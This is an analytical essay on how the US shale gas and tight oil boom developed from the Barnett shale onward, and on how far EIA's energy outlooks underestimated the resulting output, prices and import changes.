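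Production figures for the five wells became public in July 2003. By the end of that year, 25 other operators had applied to drill more than 100 horizontal wells across seven counties. Many of the wells still broke through into water, and companies learned to steer their drilling with three-dimensional seismic surveys and to check the fractures they created with microseismic mapping, which federal laboratories had pioneered. The number of producing Barnett wells rose from 569 in 1999 to 3,009 in 2003 and 12,157 in 2008.

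Companies then looked for other shales that would respond in the same way. Southwestern Energy announced in 2004 that it was leasing and drilling the Fayetteville Shale in Arkansas. That year, Range Resources used a Barnett-style water treatment on a well in the Marcellus Shale of Pennsylvania. Chesapeake Energy announced the Haynesville Shale of Louisiana and East Texas in 2008. O'Sullivan (2024) charts all three and the Woodford in Oklahoma among the plays behind the growth in shale output after 2005. The Marcellus is one of the eastern shales that the government had begun studying in the 1970s, but it became a major source of gas only after companies applied the methods they had developed in Texas.

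### Public research or private trial?

In *Where the Shale Gas Revolution Came From*, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, credits the boom largely to over 25 years of federal programmes that worked with private gas companies. Earth Track's *How subsidies aided the US shale oil and gas boom* adds that federal subsidies raised the returns investors could expect. Wang and Krupnick agree that policy helped begin shale gas development, but they think Mitchell was primarily responsible for developing the Barnett, and that this development did the most to start the boom.

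The end of the tax credit is a rough test of how much Barnett drilling depended on it. New wells stopped qualifying after 1992, and drilling for unconventional gas fell markedly across the country in 1993 and 1994, but the number of Barnett wells Mitchell drilled each year more than doubled. Mitchell had never gained much from the credit, partly because the 1978 act named only shale of Devonian age. The Barnett is younger, so the company had to register it as "tight gas", which earned a smaller credit. Kuuskraa and colleagues concluded that the credit had helped pay for early testing, but that companies had developed the great bulk of Barnett output without it.

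Public research is harder to dismiss as a cause. The National Research Council attributed half of the growth in Appalachian shale gas to the federal programme, but only a tenth of the growth in the basin that contains the Barnett shale, and it did not name the techniques behind that tenth. It found the Department of Energy's part in developing horizontal drilling "absent or minimal". But the department helped pay for a record-sized fracturing job that Mitchell carried out in another formation in 1978, and when Mitchell began work on the Barnett, it used the eastern shales as its model.

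Few drilling methods can be patented and competitors soon copy them, so a private company also needed another way to profit from what it learned. In the United States landowners usually own the minerals under their land, so Mitchell Energy could lease a large area cheaply, prove that it held recoverable gas, and sell. In 1987 George Mitchell put off his engineers' proposal to bring in the Gas Research Institute because he feared publicity would raise the price of leases. By 2000 the company had leased the land it wanted, and it began to advertise the field.

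These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different years. Public money explains much of the shale gas produced in the 1980s, and Mitchell's persistence explains the breakthrough of 1997 to 1999. Higher prices contributed a great deal to the rush after 2003. Gas averaged about $2 at the wellhead in 1998 and 1999, and over $5 for most of the period from 2003 to 2008.

### Output per well

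Barnett wells improved over three decades. The first three rows of the table show how much gas analysts or the company expected a vertical well to produce over its life. The last two rows, from *Lessons Learned from 20 Years of Production in the Barnett Shale* (Gupta, Middleton and colleagues, 2014), show how long a typical well took to produce its first 1 bcf.

| Wells drilled | Output |
|---|---|
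| 1985–1990 | 0.4–0.5 bcf in total |
| 1991–1996 | 0.8–0.9 bcf in total |
| About 1999 | 1–1.25 bcf in total |
| 2007 | 1 bcf in seven years |
| 2011 | 1 bcf in three years |

In *The shale gas revolution*, Middleton, Gupta and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to 20,000 wells and 23 years, and concluded that new technology, improved through practice, had doubled the amount of gas extracted. Their data for wells drilled in 1998, 2006 and 2014 show a large rise in average output.

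Progress was uneven. Gupta and colleagues found that wells from 1994 to 1999 had produced more gas in total than those from 2000 to 2006, probably because companies had fractured the older ones again. Output from Mitchell's original 1981 well rose from 0.25 million to over 1.1 million cubic feet a day after it was fractured again. Learning explains only part of the rise in output per well, because later wells were also longer and cost several times as much. In *Big Frack Attack*, Pirrong (2023) tried to isolate the effect of practice, counting both better wells and the extra wells that lower costs made worthwhile. His median estimate across the producing basins is that practice added 19 percent to the growth in gas output.

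### What one well had to earn

The break-even price of gas for a single well is approximately

P = (C / (D × R) + O) / S

where C is the cost of drilling and fracturing, R the total recovery, O the operating cost per thousand cubic feet, and S the share of revenue left after royalties and state tax. D allows for the wait: at a 10 percent return, gas that arrives years later is worth less today. S is 0.69 on the terms in Berman and Carson (2007), in *Revisiting the Barnett Shale*, who also supply the cost figures for horizontal wells.

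The calculations below use D = 0.6 for vertical wells, because a representative well from the 1990s produced about two-fifths of its expected total in three years. They use D = 0.8 for horizontal wells, which produced about half of their total in the first year, according to *Lessons from the Barnett Shale imply caution in other shale plays* (Berman, 2009). The prices are rough because the operating cost of 50 cents for vertical wells is an assumption.

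| Barnett well | Cost | Recovery | Operating cost | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, gel, early 1990s | $0.85m | 0.85 bcf | $0.50 | $3.10 |
| Vertical, slick water, 1999 | $0.55m | 1.1 bcf | $0.50 | $1.90 |
| Horizontal, operators' estimate | $3.0m | 2.5 bcf | $1.25 | $4.00 |
| Horizontal, Berman's 2007 average | $3.0m | 1.24 bcf | $1.25 | $6.20 |
| Horizontal, Berman's 2009 average | $3.0m | 0.84 bcf | $1.25 | $8.30 |

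The first row shows why Mitchell's contract mattered. Good vertical wells in the 1990s started at 500,000 cubic feet a day or less and lost money at a market price of about $2. With the contract's extra $1.25, they just about broke even. Slick water brought the break-even price below the market price. This fits what a Mitchell vice-president told the trade press in *Mitchell succeeds with light sand fracing in Barnett shale* (Fletcher, 2000), that the programme was lucrative even at $2.

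Horizontal wells did not lower the break-even price further, at least at first. They produced far more gas sooner and worked where vertical wells had failed, but they needed the high gas prices of the mid-2000s to be profitable. Even at those prices, profitability depended on how much gas each well would eventually produce, and estimates from the industry and its critics differed by a factor of three.

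Berman and Carson calculated that a well had to produce 1.52 bcf over ten years to break even at $6.25, and that only 28 percent of 1,966 horizontal wells would do so. Their threshold looks too high. It almost exactly matches the result of spreading output evenly over the ten years, but real wells peak early, so about 1.2 bcf would be enough. Two years later, after many wells had declined faster than expected, Berman cut his estimate of average recovery by a third and put the average horizontal well's life at 7.5 years.

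Berman underestimated how much gas the wells would produce. The typical 2007 well in Gupta and colleagues' data passed 1 billion cubic feet (bcf) within seven years, more than he had expected from the average well over its whole life. Middleton and colleagues found that a well's many later years of low output add up to more gas than its first year, when output is highest. Operators had still been too optimistic. Hart Energy's *Long Live Barnett* derives an average of 1.5 bcf per well from a later study, which would put the break-even price at about $5.40.

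Companies sometimes kept drilling when wells were unprofitable, because leases lapsed unless they drilled within a few years and some financing contracts required them to keep drilling whatever the price. Output could therefore exceed what a calculation like this one would justify.

### What an observer could have known

By the summer of 2000, the trade press had reported that Mitchell had doubled its Barnett output in about a year, to 172 million cubic feet a day, and was still recovering less than a tenth of the gas in place. The company thought it had room for another 2,000 to 5,000 wells. At 1.25 bcf each, 5,000 wells would yield about 6 Tcf. The 1998 estimate by Kuuskraa and colleagues for the whole Barnett was 10 Tcf, about half a year of national production. On these figures, the Barnett was a large new field but hardly a new era in gas supply, and the people with the best access to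 the data did not foresee one either. Mitchell had put itself up for sale in October 1999 and had received no offer it considered fair, which Stevens blamed on depressed share prices in the industry. One consultant, Reeves, in *An Overview of the Barnett Shale Gas Play*, did expect the field to play a significant part in US supply within a decade.

Forecasters had their best chance to change their minds about shale gas in the second half of 2003. Devon's results became public a month after Greenspan's testimony and two months before the National Petroleum Council published its scenarios. The results showed that horizontal wells could succeed outside the favourable core of the Barnett, and the rush for permits showed that competitors believed it. But the evidence came from five wells, none much more than a year old, in a field that supplied about 1 percent of the country's gas, and nobody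 had shown that another shale would behave like the Barnett.

By 2006 the Barnett had more than 6,000 producing wells, and companies were leasing land in Arkansas and Pennsylvania. At the $4.72 price that the AEO2006 Reference case projected for 2012, a typical horizontal well would have been comfortably profitable if it recovered as much gas as operators estimated, but would have lost money if it recovered only as much as Berman estimated. Most of the wells that could have shown which estimate was right were less than three years old.

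An observer with no view on recovery could still have projected shale gas output from its past growth. Shale gas rose from 1.6 percent of US gas output in 2000 to 4.1 percent in 2005, as its volume grew by about 19 percent a year. Another five years of growth at that rate would have brought shale output to about 1.8 Tcf in 2010, but actual output was about 4.9 Tcf.

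## How gas output broke the ranges and the outlooks were revised, 2008 to 2012

In 2011 the United States produced 22.9 Tcf of dry gas. Only three years earlier, EIA had projected less than that for 2030 in every AEO2008 case compared above.

### Price, then output, then imports

The table compares the annual output EIA recorded with the 2030 production ranges in two editions. The last two columns show how far output exceeded the top of each range, as a multiple of that range's width.

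| Year | Output, Tcf | AEO2006 range (18.8–24.4) | AEO2008 range (16.9–21.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2010 | 21.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2011 | 22.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 2012 | 24.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 2013 | 24.3 | 0.0 | +0.6 |

Output stayed within the older edition's range longer because that edition's rapid technology case reached 24.4 Tcf, and output in 2013 was still just short of that. By 2015, output was 27.1 Tcf, above the top of that range by half the range's width.

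Output in 2013 was already 12 percent above the highest case for 2030, an overshoot of 0.6 range widths. Output passed the nearer ranges sooner. In EIA's *Results from Side Cases* (2008), the technology and LNG cases run from 18.6 to 20.5 Tcf for 2020, and output passed the top of that range in 2009. For 2010, the same cases run only from 19.3 to 19.5 Tcf. Output that year was 1.9 Tcf, or 10 percent, above the highest of them. That gap was about ten times the width of the range, mostly because the cases differed so little.

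Gas prices moved outside the projected range before output did. The average wellhead price fell from about $8 per thousand cubic feet in 2008 to about $3.70 in 2009. Adjusted for inflation, the 2009 price was about $3.30 in the dollars used in AEO2006 and $3.50 in those used in AEO2008.

| Variable | AEO2006 range for 2030 | Left it | AEO2008 range for 2030 | Left it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellhead price | $4.97–7.71 | 2009 | $5.49–12.55 | 2009 |
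| Production, Tcf | 18.8–24.4 | by 2015 | 16.9–21.6 | 2011 |
| Net imports, Tcf | ≈2.3–10.5 | by 2015 | 1.6–8.3 | by 2015 |

The 2009 price was below the bottom of the AEO2006 range by 0.6 of that range's width, and below the bottom of the AEO2008 range by 0.3 of its width. The second figure is smaller mainly because the three "limited" cases widen the AEO2008 range by raising its top. Without them the miss would be 0.9. The projections look no better if the comparison uses a year earlier than 2030. In EIA's *Increases in Natural Gas Use Are Moderated by High Prices*, part of AEO2006, the lowest Reference case price is $4.46, in 2016.

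Net imports stayed in range the longest. (EIA gives net imports for only some AEO2006 cases, so the ends of that range are consumption minus production, with a small correction.) Net imports were 2.6 Tcf in 2010, well below the 4.35 Tcf that EIA had projected for that year in the AEO2006 Reference case, but still inside the 2030 ranges of both AEO2006 and AEO2008. In 2015 they were 0.9 Tcf, below the AEO2006 range by 0.2 of its width and below the AEO2008 range by 0.1 of its width. Net imports stayed inside the ranges for several years because EIA's LNG cases were widely spread. But imports fell mainly because domestic output grew, an effect that is much smaller in EIA's rapid technology cases.

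### How much of it was the recession?

The US economy was in recession from December 2007 to June 2009, so a low gas price in 2009 is weak evidence of a supply boom. *The 'Shale Gas Revolution'* (Stevens, 2010), a report for the London institute Chatham House, treats the recession and the growth of shale gas as separate causes of the slack market.

The recession probably explains most of the 2009 price drop. Americans used slightly less gas that year than in 2008, even though its price had halved. Cheaper gas normally increases use, so demand at any given price must have fallen sharply. Output rose by only about 2 percent.

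The recession cannot explain why output exceeded the projection, however, because weak demand lowers both the price and the quantity sold. In 2010 the country produced 11 percent more gas than EIA had projected in the AEO2008 Reference case, and producers sold it for about a third less than projected, a combination that requires a shift in supply. Total supply, counting production and net imports, was also about 3 percent higher in 2010 than EIA had projected before the worst of the recession, so by then consumption no longer fell short of the projection.

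Import data support the same conclusion. In a world recession, LNG sellers have spare cargoes, and the United States had the terminals and storage to take them. Early in 2009, Russell Gold reported in the Wall Street Journal that analysts expected these cargoes to go there, with one calling North America "the market of last resort". If weak demand had been the main force, LNG imports should have surged, but they stayed below 1 Tcf a year.

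Oil and gas prices both collapsed in the recession, but by 2011 oil was back near $100 a barrel, while gas sold for about $4 per million Btu. This comparison is weaker evidence than the American quantities, because oil trades worldwide and Asian demand helped its price recover. But gas still cost about $3.70 in 2013, four years into the recovery, when the recession was no longer a plausible reason for the low price.

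### Five revisions

The next table shows how EIA's Reference case changed. The second and third columns come from EIA's retrospective. A dash marks a figure left out of this comparison.

| Edition | Total output for 2013, Tcf | Error | Long-range shale output, Tcf | Unproved shale resource, Tcf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2008 | 19.4 | −20.1% | 2.2 in 2030 | – |
| AEO2009 | 19.5 | −19.9% | – | – |
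| AEO2010 | 18.9 | −22.2% | 6.0 in 2035 | 347 |
| AEO2011 | 21.7 | −10.5% | 12.2 in 2035 | 827 |
| AEO2012 | 22.8 | −6.3% | – | 482 |
| AEO2013 | 24.0 | −1.2% | 14.2 in 2030 | – |

EIA's projection of shale gas output in 2030 rose more than sixfold in five years. AEO2008 projected 2.2 Tcf, which actual output had already exceeded by 2009. EIA reports that shale output grew by an average of 48 percent a year starting in 2006, and that in 2009 it made up 16 percent of US gas output, or about 3.4 Tcf. EIA's *Shale gas is a global phenomenon* (2011) puts shale output at 4.87 Tcf in 2010.

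EIA revised its import projections first. In AEO2009, released in December 2008, it projected LNG imports of 1.2 Tcf in 2025, down from 4.1 Tcf three editions earlier, according to Gold. It expected all imported gas, by ship and by pipeline, to supply less than 3 percent of US consumption by 2030, down from 16 percent in 2007. But it hardly changed its projection of gas output for 2013.

In AEO2010, EIA lowered its gas output projection from the year before. The new figure for 2013, only three years ahead, was 22 percent too low. No other edition from 1994 to 2014 underestimated output by as large a percentage in any year through 2013. The 2006 edition, prepared four years earlier without any evidence from the boom, missed 2013 by 19 percent.

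In each edition from AEO2009 to AEO2012, EIA updated its starting point to the latest data and then projected that growth would pause or reverse. AEO2009 projected that output would peak in 2009 and then fall. AEO2010 had the starting level right, at 20.6 Tcf in 2009, but projected an 8 percent decline by 2013. Output instead rose 18 percent over that period. AEO2011, published in April 2011, projected a dip that year before a recovery, and its figure for 2011 was 8 percent too low. AEO2012 still projected a drop in 2013.

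A projected decline was a reasonable guess after the price of gas had just fallen by half. In EIA's model, companies drill fewer wells when gas is cheap. But the cost of producing gas was falling too, and, as described above, leases and financing contracts kept some companies drilling at a loss. EIA's *AEO2012 Early Release Overview* (2012) adds that companies also kept drilling because some shales yield oil and gas liquids, which are worth more than dry gas for the same energy.

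EIA's long-term view changed sharply in AEO2011, when it more than doubled the shale resource in its model. It also changed how it projected gas prices, so that they depended less on the price of oil (EIA, *Annual Energy Outlook 2011*, 2011). The projected wellhead price stayed under $5 until 2022, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. The Alaska pipeline was no longer economic at such prices, and EIA removed it from the Reference case. A presentation by the head of EIA, Newell (2011), shows net imports supplying 1 percent of US gas in 2035, down from 6 percent in AEO2010.

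In January 2012, EIA projected that the United States would become a net exporter of LNG in 2016 and of natural gas overall in 2021. Four years earlier, none of its published cases showed net gas exports.

### The shale cases of AEO2010

EIA took shale into account in AEO2010. Its *Importance of low-permeability natural gas reservoirs* describes three new side cases built for that edition. In the No Shale Gas Drilling case, companies drill no new shale wells in the lower 48 states from 2010 onward, and output from existing wells declines. In the No Low-Permeability Gas Drilling case, they also stop drilling in tight sandstone and carbonate rock. The High Shale Gas Resource case assumes that each shale has room for twice as many new wells, which increases the shale gas resource from 347 to 652 Tcf.

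The table shows the results for 2035, with volumes in Tcf and Henry Hub prices per million Btu in 2008 dollars. The highest and lowest production figures come from LNG Industry's *Shale gas outlook* (2010), which reprints an EIA text. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from EIA's percentages.

| Case | Production | Net imports | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Shale Gas Resource | 25.9 | 0.8 | $7.62 |
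| Reference | 23.3 | ≈1.4 | $8.88 |
| No Shale Gas Drilling | ≈19.1 | ≈3.6 | $10.37 |
| No Low-Permeability Gas Drilling | 17.4 | ≈4.4 | $10.88 |

The range of projected production for 2035 spans 8.5 Tcf, more than in AEO2006 or AEO2008, but most of it lies below the Reference case. Two of the three cases assume that drilling stops, which hardly anyone expected. The bottom of the range is 5.9 Tcf below the Reference case, while the top is only 2.6 Tcf above it. In 2012, actual output passed the Reference case projection for 2035, and by 2015 it had passed the top of the range.

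In the high case, EIA also kept the amount of gas from each well unchanged. That was the assumption that most needed testing, because typical Barnett wells drilled in 2011 produced their first billion cubic feet in less than half the time that 2007 wells took.

EIA wrote that the three AEO2010 cases were "likely to be extremes". A year later, the AEO2011 Reference case, EIA's central projection, exceeded the AEO2010 high case in both shale resources (827 Tcf against 652) and 2035 production (26.3 Tcf against 25.9).

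### How much gas is in the shale?

A technically recoverable resource is the volume that companies could produce with current technology, whatever the cost. For a shale it is roughly

R = A × w × E

where A is the area that analysts think will produce, w the number of wells that fit in a square mile, and E the average amount of gas that a well yields over its life. For a shale with few wells, each factor is partly a guess, and errors multiply. If all three are 30 percent too high, the estimate is 2.2 times too large.

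Recovery per well is the hardest figure to estimate. Michael Schaal of EIA wrote in a letter about AEO2011 that nobody can fully know how much a well will produce until its owner plugs and abandons it. Most shale wells were only a few years old at the time, and their owners expected them to produce for decades.

EIA raised its estimate of unproved shale gas, meaning gas beyond the proved reserves that companies report, from 347 Tcf in AEO2010 to 827 Tcf in AEO2011. (Other accounts give 353 or 368 Tcf for AEO2010, probably because they count slightly different categories of gas.) Including 35 Tcf of proved reserves, the AEO2011 total was 862 Tcf. According to EIA's *Review of Emerging Resources*, 750 Tcf of this came from a report by the consultancy INTEK. The Marcellus formation accounted for 410 Tcf, nearly half of the unproved total.

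For AEO2012, EIA cut the total to 482 Tcf and the Marcellus estimate to 141 Tcf. The Marcellus accounted for more than three-quarters of the cut. EIA explained that it had far more data than a year before because drilling there had accelerated in 2010 and 2011, with daily output doubling during 2011 alone. It also left out wells drilled before 2008, which predated the use of modern shale methods in the formation. Industrial Info reported that EIA raised its estimates for four other shales at the same time, the Eagle Ford, Fayetteville, Haynesville and Woodford.

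The US Geological Survey (USGS), which assesses resources for the government independently of EIA, had by contrast raised its estimate for the Marcellus in August 2011, from the 2 Tcf it published in 2002 to 84 Tcf. Its 90 percent confidence range was 43 to 144 Tcf. EIA's new estimate was just below the upper limit of that range, and its old estimate was nearly three times the upper limit.

Critics of shale gas took the cut as a sign that the boom was overstated. Earth Island's *Risking Our Environment and Health to Burn a Few More Years of Natural Gas* described a bubble that had begun to deflate. But in the same edition that cut the resource estimate, EIA raised its projection of total gas output from 2010 to 2035 by 7 percent. Both revisions were possible because companies were nowhere near using up the resource. If shale output grows steadily from 3.4 Tcf in 2009 to 12.2 Tcf in 2035,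 as in AEO2011, companies extract roughly 200 Tcf in all, less than half of even the reduced estimate. Over a few decades, output depends more on the cost of the gas and the speed of drilling than on how much gas remains at the end.

EIA's model still projected more output when the resource estimate rose, because a larger resource gave it more cheap places to drill. The estimate more than doubled between AEO2010 and AEO2011, and so did projected shale output in 2035. In side cases for both AEO2011 and AEO2012, EIA raised and lowered the recovery per well by 50 percent. Halving the recovery in the AEO2012 case cut the resource to 241 Tcf and nearly doubled the cost of each unit of gas.

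### Early warnings

Others had published much larger figures before EIA did. In July 2008 the consultancy Navigant, in a study for the American Clean Skies Foundation, estimated that the country had 2,247 Tcf of gas, or 118 years of production at the 2007 rate. EIA's total in AEO2006 was 1,304 Tcf. The foundation's founder was the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, one of the largest shale gas producers, so a sceptical reader had grounds to discount the study.

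The Potential Gas Committee, a group of volunteer experts from companies, government agencies and universities, was harder to dismiss. It estimates the country's undiscovered and unproved gas every two years, and in June 2009 it raised its total from 1,321 to 1,836 Tcf, including 616 Tcf of shale gas. Six months later, EIA released the first AEO2010 results with a shale resource of 347 Tcf. EIA treated 652 Tcf as an extreme in its high case, although the committee had already published a figure close to that as its ordinary estimate.

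Early in 2008 Terry Engelder, a geologist at Penn State University, and Gary Lash suggested that companies could recover about 50 Tcf from the Marcellus. In 2009, as drilling picked up, Engelder estimated 489 Tcf, more than EIA's figure for all the shales in the country. His estimate was 1.2 times EIA's 2011 estimate for the Marcellus, but about 3.5 times EIA's 2012 estimate and nearly six times the USGS estimate of August 2011. That USGS estimate was more than 40 times the one the survey had made in 2002.

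These people had seen that there was a great deal of gas, which is different from predicting that output would rise by half within a decade. A figure like "118 years of production" even suggests constant output. To predict annual output, a forecaster also needed to estimate costs and how fast companies would drill, and producers had the best evidence on both. Gold reported early in 2009 that new wells in the Haynesville were starting at 24 million cubic feet a day and made money at $4 per million Btu. He also quoted an energy consultant, Jim Jensen, who thought that North America might turn out to be self-sufficient in gas. Producers had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the dispute over the Barnett showed that their estimates of recovery were too optimistic. But they were much more accurate than their critics about the price at which they could keep increasing output.

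EIA warned in the preface to AEO2006 that technological breakthroughs, like severe weather and strikes, are random events that nobody can anticipate. That may be a fair description of the breakthrough in 1997, when Mitchell's engineers tried slick-water fracturing. But by 2008 the breakthrough was ten years old and the Barnett had more than 12,000 producing wells. The open question was how far the technique would spread.

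Intelligence analysts also missed the shale boom. In November 2008 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for US policymakers, published *Global Trends 2025*. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who once chaired the council, wrote for Project Syndicate in 2017 that *Global Trends 2025* projected tighter competition for energy, at a time when experts widely regarded growing dependence on imports as a limit on American influence. According to Nye, the report allowed for a technological surprise, but in renewables such as solar and wind power rather than in shale.

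Others knew about shale gas but doubted that the boom would last. Stevens warned in 2010 that uncertainty about shale was discouraging investment in other gas supplies, so the world could face serious shortages in about ten years if the boom faltered. In 2011 Gurcan Gulen, an energy economist at the University of Texas, told AAPG Explorer that people "should not believe in a new world of $4 gas for the foreseeable future". Gas averaged $3.52 in 2025, when a dollar was worth considerably less than in 2011.

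### Idle terminals and the turn at Sabine Pass

In 2005 EIA projected that the country would import about 9 Tcf of gas, net of exports, in 2025. Ten years later it projected net exports of 4 Tcf for the same year. At $5 per thousand cubic feet, the difference of 13 Tcf is worth $65 billion a year. The country as a whole was better off than projected, but investors who had built on the basis of the earlier outlooks lost money.

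Within a year of Greenspan's 2003 testimony, companies were planning 40 new or expanded LNG terminals in North America, according to a federal count that Gold cites. By March 2005 the number was 55. In early 2009 six of them existed, and most stood idle. LNG supplied just over 1 percent of US gas consumption in 2008, or roughly 0.3 Tcf, while EIA expected import capacity to reach 5.2 Tcf in 2009.

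Cheniere Energy of Houston had bet more on imports than any other company. Its chief executive, Charif Souki, decided in 2000 to build several terminals on the Gulf Coast and charge other companies a fee to use them. The share price rose from around $10 in 2004 to about $44 in 2006. In April 2008 Cheniere opened its Sabine Pass terminal in Cameron Parish, whose capacity of 2.6 billion cubic feet a day EIA had counted on in AEO2006. Three tankers had called there by the end of the year. A typical tanker carries about 3 billion cubic feet of gas, so their combined cargo would have kept the terminal running at full capacity for three or four days.

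Total and Chevron had contracted for half of the capacity. Cheniere had kept the other half, which earned nothing while it was empty. The company laid off more than half of its 360 employees and borrowed $250 million at 12 percent interest, up from the 7 or 8 percent it was used to paying. Its shares fell below $5.

Souki, who sold access to foreign gas, told Gold that he had never expected gas prices to rise so fast between 2002 and 2005. High prices made import terminals look profitable, but they also paid for the early horizontal wells, which at first lost money if gas sold for much less than $4, or perhaps $6. Once companies learned to drill those wells more cheaply, they could make money without the high prices that the terminals still needed.

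In early 2009 Souki still expected the imports to come. In June 2010 Cheniere announced that it would add equipment at Sabine Pass to liquefy American gas and ship it abroad. The site already had docks, storage tanks and pipeline connections, but the liquefaction plant was by far the largest expense. Gulen thought exports were "a tough proposition". Even if producers could sell gas at $3, which he doubted, liquefying and shipping it would raise the price in Europe to $6 or $7, and Qatar, Algeria and Nigeria could sell for less. He saw better prospects in Japan and South Korea, where buyers paid prices tied to oil.

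The Department of Energy approved LNG exports from Sabine Pass to most of the world in May 2011, and Cheniere began building the liquefaction plant in 2012. In AEO2012, EIA assumed that the United States would export 1.1 billion cubic feet of LNG a day starting in 2016 and 2.2 billion starting in 2019, which was the amount Cheniere had permission to export.

Breaking Energy reported that by November 2012 gas executives were admitting the change had caught them off guard. Jean Abiteboul, who ran Cheniere's international business, told a conference he took comfort in thinking that "you cannot be wrong twice in the same way in both directions". Cheniere's first export cargo left Sabine Pass in February 2016.

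## Tight oil: the second surprise, 2006 to 2015

US crude oil output fell to 5.0 million barrels a day in 2008, the lowest since the 1940s, then rose to 9.4 million by 2015. Most of the increase came from shale and other dense rock, which companies drilled and fractured much as they had the gas shales. Forecasters had already seen this happen with gas, but they underestimated oil by more.

### Crude output and imports in 2030

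The table shows EIA's projections for 2030, in mb/d, from three editions published just before output began to rise. The figures come from the fuel chapters of AEO2006 and AEO2007 and from EIA's *Electricity Prices Moderate in the Near Term, Then Rise Gradually* (2008), the matching chapter of AEO2008. Those marked ≈ are converted from the energy units in the price-case tables of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2007* (2007) and its 2008 successor.

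| Case | Crude, AEO2006 | Crude, AEO2007 | Crude, AEO2008 | Net imports, AEO2006 | Net imports, AEO2007 | Net imports, AEO2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
| Slow technology | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Rapid technology | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Low price | – | ≈5.3 | ≈5.2 | – | ≈19.4 | ≈14.4 |
| High price | – | ≈6.1 | ≈6.4 | – | ≈12.1 | ≈9.5 |
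| Arctic refuge open | 5.2 | – | – | – | – | – |

In each edition, when EIA assumed 50 percent faster technical progress, its projection of crude output in 2030 rose by only 0.3 mb/d. In AEO2006, the projection rose by twice as much, 0.6 mb/d, if Congress opened the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska to drilling.

High prices raise projected output more, though mostly through fuels other than crude oil. In the high price case of AEO2006, total petroleum output (crude, gas liquids, synthetic fuels and the volume gained in refining) is 10.3 mb/d in 2030, about 1.7 mb/d more than in the Reference case. About 1.5 mb/d of the increase comes from turning coal and natural gas into liquids and from heating oil shale. Crude output rises little above the Reference case because EIA paired the high price with a domestic oil resource 15 percent smaller. In EIA's 2008 tables, the two assumptions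 offset each other so closely that crude output in 2020 is slightly higher in the low price case than in the high price case.

EIA acknowledged in *World Oil Prices in AEO2007* (2007) that its price cases "do not bound the set of all possible outcomes". None of them combined high oil prices with high US production, but the country had both from 2011 to 2014. The US benchmark price averaged more than $90 a barrel in each of those years, or around $80 in 2005 dollars, fairly close to the $89 that AEO2007 projected for 2020 in its high price case. But US output reached 8.8 million barrels a day in 2014, while the high price case projected only about 6.0 million for 2020.

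Nobody else's central forecast had prices like these. Nelson reported in *EIA ’06 outlook for higher crude prices* that EIA had already raised its own projection for 2025 by about $21, to $54 a barrel in 2004 dollars. A year later, the forecasts for 2030 in EIA's *Comparison with Other Projections* (2007) ranged from $40 to EIA's own $59.

The next table shows the overshoot relative to the full range of cases above, again in multiples of each range's width. The 2025 output figure is the record that Rigzone (2026) reports from EIA data.

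| Crude output, mb/d | AEO2006 range (4.2–5.2) | AEO2007 range (4.8–6.1) | AEO2008 range (5.0–6.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: 6.5 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2015: 9.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| 2025: 13.6 | +8.4 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

With the technology cases alone, the AEO2007 overshoot in 2015 would be 4.1 range widths instead of 2.5. Crude output in 2015 was 59 percent above the 2030 projection in the AEO2008 rapid technology case, while gas output that year was 31 percent above the gas projection in the same case.

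The projections also went from slightly too high to too low within two years. EIA's Reference cases projected 2010 crude output of 5.9 mb/d in AEO2006, about 5.7 in AEO2007 and about 5.9 in AEO2008, but companies produced 5.5. In 2012, output exceeded the top of all three projected ranges.

Net imports fell to 4.7 mb/d in 2015. That was below the lowest case in both AEO2007 and AEO2008, by about as much as the lowest case was below the highest. Tight oil explains only part of the gap, because consumption was also lower than projected. AEO2007 projected that Americans' use of liquid fuels would rise from 20.7 mb/d in 2005 to 26.9 mb/d in 2030, but it has stayed near or below the 2005 level. EIA corrected much of this error in AEO2008, which lowered projected consumption by 4.1 mb/d, partly because Congress had tightened fuel-economy standards. Projected imports fell by 4.0 mb/d, while projected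 crude output rose by only 0.2 mb/d.

EIA was more optimistic about crude in AEO2009, whose Reference case projects output of about 7.4 mb/d in 2030. The following year's fuel chapter, EIA's *State portfolio standards increase renewable generating capacity* (2010), projects that the country will import 45 percent of its liquid fuels in 2035 in the Reference case, 30 percent with high oil prices and 62 percent with low ones. The actual share fell below 30 percent in 2014. The chapter's chart of crude output in five cases has a scale that ends at 10 mb/d, a level that actual output passed in 2018.

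### The new sources EIA expected

EIA knew about the Bakken, a layer of oil-bearing rock under North Dakota and Montana. AEO2007 projected that onshore output outside Alaska would hold steady at about 2.9 mb/d because of higher prices, better recovery from old fields, and recent discoveries in the "Bakken shale formation in Montana". By 2015 that output had reached about 7.4 mb/d.

The outlooks projected more output from other sources, including coal-to-liquids, in which a plant turns coal into gas and then turns the gas into diesel and similar fuels. All three editions projected that American output would begin in 2011. The Reference case projected 2030 output of 0.76 mb/d in AEO2006, 0.44 in AEO2007 and 0.24 in AEO2008, and the high price cases projected between 1.2 and 1.7. No company opened a commercial plant. In AEO2010, EIA noted that the cost and risk of building a nearly first-of-a-kind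 plant had deterred investors, and that possible limits on greenhouse gases made them more wary.

Oil shale contains solid organic matter that never turned into oil, so producers have to mine the rock and heat it, or heat it in the ground. In the high price case of AEO2006, EIA projected production of 405,000 barrels a day in 2030, but warned that costs would remain highly uncertain until somebody built a demonstration project. It cut the figure to 140,000 in AEO2008. In AEO2010 it added oil shale to the Reference case, projecting that commercial production would begin in 2023 and supply 1.7 percent of the country's liquid fuel by 2035. Chevron gave up its oil shale research in Colorado in 2012 and Shell did so in 2013, and commercial production did not begin in 2023.

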